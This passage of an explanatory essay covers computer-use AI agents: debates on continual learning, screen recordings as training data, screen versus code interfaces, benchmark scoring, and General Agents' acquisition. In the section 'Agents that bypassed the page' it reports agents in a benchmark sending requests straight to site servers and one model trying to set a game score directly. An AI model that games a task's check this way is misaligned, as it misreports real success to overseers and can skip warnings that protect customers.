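Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, had raised a deeper objection in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argued that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. Language models don't do this. Their abilities are fixed, and they lose whatever they learn about a user's preferences when the session ends. Patel compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes.

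If that is right, an agent could score well on OSWorld and still make a poor bookkeeper, because it would have to relearn every week that one supplier always quotes prices without tax. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even after developers had collected more data on each job.

In the same essay, Patel doubted a forecast about computer use. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that by the end of 2026 an agent would be able to do a user's taxes from start to finish, from searching email for receipts to submitting the form. Patel gave three reasons for his doubt. First, an agent may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes reinforcement learning slow and compute-intensive, and processing images takes still more compute. Second, there was no body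 of computer-use data as large as the text on the internet. Third, even ideas that seem simple in hindsight had taken years to get working. Patel judged that computer use was in its "GPT 2 era". He gave even odds that an agent could handle a small business's taxes by 2028, and even odds that AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that human and machine learning differed only in degree. He argued that people on the job mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could work the same way. Current models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but they were improving on both counts.

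Later evidence supports each of them in part. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model must work out unfamiliar interactive environments for itself, and that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Patel had already conceded to some degree that models could learn this quickly within a session. For longer memory, OpenAI added an experimental feature to its coding tool that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. This addresses Patel's complaint that a model would forget why it had made a change and then undo it. Keeping notes is still very different from learning through practice, though, and Patel expected written summaries to be brittle outside programming. As for the taxes, the November 2026 scores make 2028 look reasonable and the end of 2026 slightly too early.

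### Screen recordings as training data

Su shares Patel's worry but draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. Su's pessimism comes from how irregular software is. The same thing is an "issue" in one program, a "ticket" in another and a "card" in a third, and some shops ask for an address before payment while others ask for it after. Much of what people know about such systems is undocumented. For example, an employee learns who has to approve which purchase by getting it wrong once. Su therefore thinks it implausible that a single fixed model could capture it all, and expects a system of several adaptable parts that keeps learning.

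This is evidence against the idea of one model that can do everything on a computer, but weaker evidence against what Ozair offered. Recordings of a bank's own staff would contain many of the bank's unwritten habits, though only as they were on the day of the recording.

The hopeful half is about data. Su argues that developers have nearly exhausted the public internet, and that most of it holds only the finished products of thought: a research paper, say, without the reading, false starts and failed experiments behind it. People go through those processes on computers every day, so computer use could supply the next body of data on the scale of the internet, and one that is closer to how people think. Recordings would add the order in which things happened, though not the thinking behind a pause like the bookkeeper's. (Su's "computer-use agents" can also call APIs, so this is not an argument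 for the screen alone.)

Standard Intelligence, the team of six with 11 million hours of screen video, has gone furthest in testing the idea. That much data partly addresses Patel's second reason for doubt. The team's model, FDM-1, learns to predict the next mouse movement, click or keystroke directly from the pixels. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence* reports that the team's video encoder fits nearly two hours of video, at 30 frames a second, into a million tokens, the units in which a model takes in data. That is fewer than five tokens per frame.

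According to Sequoia Capital, FDM-1 can model a gear in the 3D program Blender, explore software to look for bugs, and, after one hour of fine-tuning (further training on the new task), drive a car around a San Francisco block. If training on recordings of people using computers helps a model steer a car, it must have taught the model something broader than where buttons are, perhaps how a video image changes in response to an action.

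However, one block is a small test, and Sequoia Capital led the company's funding round. The account gives no failure rate. It also doesn't compare the network with a similar one trained on the hour of driving but not the screen video, so nobody can tell how much the video contributed.

### Screen training or stronger models

Most of the systems that did best on OSWorld in 2026 were built differently. SiliconSnark's *Computer-Use Agents, Explained* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4, the model that passed the human baseline, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with computer use built in. Karpathy's experience also supports this approach, since he came to think his early work on web agents at OpenAI was "way too early". An agent pressing keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it learns nothing. In his view, developers had to build the language model first and then train it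 to use a computer.

The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* support him, because a model could learn to keep track of constraints and check its work from programming or long written tasks, without operating a graphical interface.

Yet developers also trained models specifically for computer use. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's results to pre-training and reinforcement learning, together with targeted training for professional settings. Fortune (2026) reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters the company had been "aspirationally training for computer use" before it was of much value to anyone. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning a contract-management company's workflows into training tasks, which is fairly close to Ozair's plan of learning a business's software from the people who know it. Astra also clicks much more accurately than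 its predecessor, scoring 92.7% against 76.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test with dense professional screens.

In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by about ten points on one coding benchmark and nine on the other, but trailed it by four points on computer use. If only general ability mattered, Astra should have led on computer use too. Separating the two effects would require comparing two copies of one model, with and without training on computer tasks, but the companies' announcements compare only finished products. Most likely, stronger general models made most of the gains possible, and training on computer tasks then produced the higher scores.

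A case for computer use as a route to AGI would imply the opposite order. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI, for that essay, as an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", which is close to Adept's old definition. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with important gaps. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 compares it with other models on fourteen benchmarks and labels one of them computer use.

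## 2025 and 2026: screens against APIs and code, and Ozair's move to Prometheus

General Agents built Ace to click and type as a person does. In 2026 the leading developers moved away from that design. Their agents still look at the screen but do a growing share of their work by writing code, which raises the question of whether the screen is the right interface for a general agent.

### The case for code

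Each time an agent looks at the screen, it takes time and costs money. In one example from *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task that takes most people under 30 seconds. A script of a few lines can do it in less than a second. In *Computer Use Is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, a post on the company Reflex's blog, palashawas wrote that computer use cost 45 times as much as structured APIs, though the ratio must vary a great deal from task to task.

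Coding agents can also do a lot of office work without clicking. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work mainly through the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gave both of them the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test meant for agents that use the screen, without adding anything to help them control the screen. Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 54.0% of the tasks, or 71.8% after an audit. The same model working from the screen scored 78.7% without an audit, so the screen-based approach's real lead was probably more than seven points.

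It could do so partly because many of the tasks are about files. A program can edit a spreadsheet file, for example, without opening the spreadsheet application. Epoch AI examined the OSWorld tasks of Xie and colleagues and found that about 15% need only the command line and a further 30% can rely heavily on Python scripts.

An agent can also combine code with clicking. Suppose the bookkeeper has 200 invoices to copy into the payment form. An agent that takes one action at a time might need a dozen actions for each invoice, or 2,400 in all, with a call to the model before every one. An agent that writes code could work out the procedure on the first invoice, then write a loop that does the clicking for the rest without calling the model before each click. The loop would open the next invoice, read the amount, fill in the form, press "Submit", check that the page shows "Saved", and stop if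 it doesn't.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba measured how much this helps in *OpenGCUA*. They ran eight models on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet access, using two set-ups. In the first, the models could use only screen actions, sent in batches. In the second, they wrote programs that mixed clicks with command-line instructions, and chose when to take a screenshot. All eight models did better in the second set-up. Results for four of them are shown here.

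| Model | Partial credit, screen only | Partial credit, screen and code | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 75.7% | 102 → 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 70.1% | 103 → 61 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9% | 64.0% | 128 → 57 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 64.9% | 191 → 76 |

The weaker models gained the most. GLM-5.3-Flash reached 55.8% when it could use a command line alongside batched screen actions, before the team added the rest of the design. Presumably it was bad at clicking but decent at programming. GPT-6 Astra gained less, but it fully completed 46.3% of the tasks, up from 36.6%, using a third as many steps.

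Checking also takes less work with code. In one run, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to copy an email draft from the screen, compare it with a saved version and click "Send" only if the two matched. But such a program catches only the errors the model wrote it to test for, and this one did not confirm that the email had been sent.

### Restaurant menus and school laptops

Code helps much less when information exists only in a form made for people. In *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Batra (2026) argued that most of the web is like this. Batra accepted that an agent looking for flights should use an API, since flight aggregators already provide them, but the talk was about the long tail of sites whose owners will probably never build one.

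Suppose a diner wants to know whether a restaurant has gluten-free dishes. Batra showed three restaurants' websites. The first listed its dishes as text in German, which a multilingual model can read. The second had a button leading to a PDF. The third was in Spanish, and its menu, behind the words "Nuestra carta", was a gallery of blurry images that ChatGPT struggled to read. An API that filtered dishes by diet would need data that the third restaurant may never have organized.

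Batra's business example was a supplier who wants to know which of perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 American school districts are buying laptops. Ithaca's schools have a procurement portal that the agent must navigate. Another district keeps its notices under Finance, then Purchasing, then Current Solicitations, where the agent finds a scanned PDF with no extractable text. A third releases the information only after a freedom-of-information request. Staff scan the request and upload it to Google Drive with the documents. A coding agent might be able to write an API for that district, but it would not have access to the district's systems or permission to change them.

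These examples are convincing evidence that APIs aren't enough, but weaker evidence that an agent has to click through a screen. The agent has to recognise images to read the Spanish menu, but a script could download the images. The freedom-of-information request only requires sending an email and waiting for a reply. Ozair's example of private business software is harder to answer, because an old desktop program may have no web page for a script to read.

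Batra did not claim that agents should imitate people in everything. Navigator, the browser agent in the talk, can fill in a whole form at once by running JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, and then check the next screenshot to see whether it worked. The screenshot matters because a page sometimes conveys information only through its appearance. For example, one shop selling cubes of osmium greys out the sizes that are out of stock. A script that searched the text of the drop-down list would find the product's name but not whether it was in stock.

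Yutori, which makes Navigator, sells this approach, and the performance figures in the talk came from a fairly easy test. Batra reported eight failures in 300 tasks on Online-Mind2Web, and a cost of about $0.80 per task against $2.30 for a competitor. On the much harder OSWorld 2.0, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Navigator n2 45.5% partial credit within 150 steps, close to GPT-5.5's 46.7%. Batra also forecast that browser tasks would eventually cost less than a penny and take under a tenth of a second. The browser service would then in effect be the API, because a customer could send a request and receive structured data without caring that an agent had clicked through a website to get it.

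### Agents that bypassed the page

Many websites with no public API have a private one. When a visitor presses "Book", the page sends a request to the site's server, and an agent that works out the format can send the request itself. In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* drew attention to agents doing this in OSWorld 2.0. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 used JavaScript to read the site's source, found the address that accepts reservations and sent a reservation there. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to play a game and tried to set its score to 150 directly.

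A Hacker News commenter understood the complaint to be about agents making "direct CDP calls", which are commands sent to the browser through its debugging interface. Most cases in the post instead involve scripts run inside the page and requests sent to the website's server. Steelman Labs also wrote that agents had bypassed most of the tasks, which is probably an overstatement. The company is developing a rival design with a separate, fast model for controlling the mouse. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to those and 37% to the screen.

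The rules permitted much of this. As another commenter explained, OSWorld gives the agent a full Linux computer and lets it use the terminal. Only the final state counts, so a shortcut earns the same credit. The XLANG Lab did look for loopholes that would let an agent earn credit without doing what the user asked. In a separate analysis of what makes the tasks difficult, it treated an agent that skipped a difficulty as untested on it.

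An OSWorld 2.0 score is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can book a hotel, but weaker evidence that it can do so through a booking page. There is reason to discount the score when judging how well the agent would handle the bookkeeper's 1990s accounting program, though it is hard to say by how much. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.1% using only screen actions, which suggests that the best models can manage without shortcuts. But even an agent limited to the mouse and keyboard may be able to open a terminal and type a script.

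People succeed more than 95% of the time on WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reactions and motor control. Steelman Labs says models remain far behind.

Bypassing the page can also produce worse results. The XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5's approach worked less well when a constraint appeared only in the visible workflow. For example, a payment form might warn that somebody has already paid invoice 1047, and an agent that posts directly to the server would miss the warning. One Hacker News commenter, noting that the game had required a score of only 100, did not want an agent that behaved the same way correcting a customer's balance.

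Other scoring problems make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. Most of these errors came from evaluators rejecting valid solutions, and the rest came from broken tasks.

One remedy is to score intermediate steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) does this with more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Parts of a task are normally easier than the whole, so the lower score may come partly from agents reaching the right result by a route the subgoals don't cover.

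### Products that use both

The choice between screen and code was less stark in products than in arguments. Generative AI Newsletter reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, looks for direct integrations and browser access before it takes control of the screen. Screen control lets the agent attempt a job when those other methods are unavailable.

In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate a computer by writing code, and keeps its older tool for individual mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative. The code often calls PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys, so the model often still uses the mouse and keyboard, but through a program. MarketScale's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pitch is to skip integrations* describes the product's appeal as running existing software without custom integrations. Ace had much the same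 appeal 17 months earlier.

Some agents switch methods from one click to the next. *On Computer Use* (2026), a developer's account of delegating everyday computer work to agents, describes an open-source tool that gives the model both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. If the tree lists the "Save" button, the agent presses it by its number in the list. If not, it clicks at a position in the image. The developer had stopped caring whether an agent called an API or clicked, as long as the job got done, and had given the agents all the necessary passwords. OpenAI's more cautious guide advises developers to restrict which sites and actions an agent can use and to have the user confirm purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse.

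This shift exposes a limitation in the training method Ozair described. Recordings of office staff contain clicks and keystrokes, because few bookkeepers write scripts. A model that only imitated them would copy 200 invoices one at a time instead of writing a loop. *CUA-Universe* (Wang, 2026) describes training a small model on examples that mixed screen actions with commands. The model's success rate on OSWorld rose by 16.8 percentage points, and it needed 57% fewer steps. The researchers produced the examples by steering agents along efficient routes and keeping only the runs they could verify. General Agents could have added examples like these to its recordings, but they would not have come from people doing their normal work.

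Screen recordings would still be valuable for programs that code can't reach. *GUI vs. CLI*, which compared screen agents with command-line agents, found that screen agents were limited by unreliable interaction over long jobs, and command-line agents by how much software their commands covered. The kind of recordings Ozair proposed might make screen agents more reliable, but they would not let commands cover more software.

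### General Agents after the acquisition

On 26 November 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that Project Prometheus, a start-up led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, had acquired General Agents. The acquisition apparently took place in June, about two months after Ace's release and well before most of these developments. The deal reportedly closed soon after Ozair attended an AI event that Bajaj hosted. Ozair, Guss and a few colleagues joined Prometheus. PYMNTS gave a similar account and added that Prometheus's plans for Ace were unknown. Both outlets were relaying the same Wired report, so they do not corroborate each other.

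General Agents' job ads are dated months after the company's reported sale. The company may have kept hiring under its own name, or the recruitment site may have relisted old ads.

Prometheus has a very different purpose from General Agents. PYMNTS quoted General Agents' website as describing routine tasks that need "only minimal cognitive effort", such as filling in forms and copying information between programs. In June 2026 Bezos and Bajaj said they wanted to build an "artificial general engineer", according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*. Bezos gave the example of a jet engine that needs 10% more thrust, which might take a manufacturer ten years to develop. Prometheus hopes to make such work at least ten times faster. The phrase "artificial general engineer" recalls AGI, but an AI engineer could be very general within engineering and still lack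 many other human abilities.

Axios reports that Prometheus works on what comes before production, such as prototyping, and not on robotics or factory automation. It now looks unlikely, then, that Prometheus wanted General Agents for industrial robots. SiliconANGLE had guessed that it did, because robotics researchers use similar models.

A connection with engineering software is more plausible. Engineers do much of their design work in programs with complex graphical interfaces, and Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on. Recording how engineers use these programs would be one way to create such data, and General Agents had experience making and training on recordings of this kind. But this is inference, because Bezos and Bajaj would not say how they are training their system, and neither Prometheus nor Ozair appears to have publicly linked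 Ace to engineering. Prometheus may have wanted the researchers and had little use for the product.

If Prometheus is trying this, it has chosen difficult software. Cua, which makes tools for computer-use agents, reported that the best frontier agent completed only 6 of 25 expert tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards. Many design programs also accept scripts, so an artificial engineer might do much of its work without clicking. Ozair appears to have said nothing publicly about computer-use agents since the acquisition.
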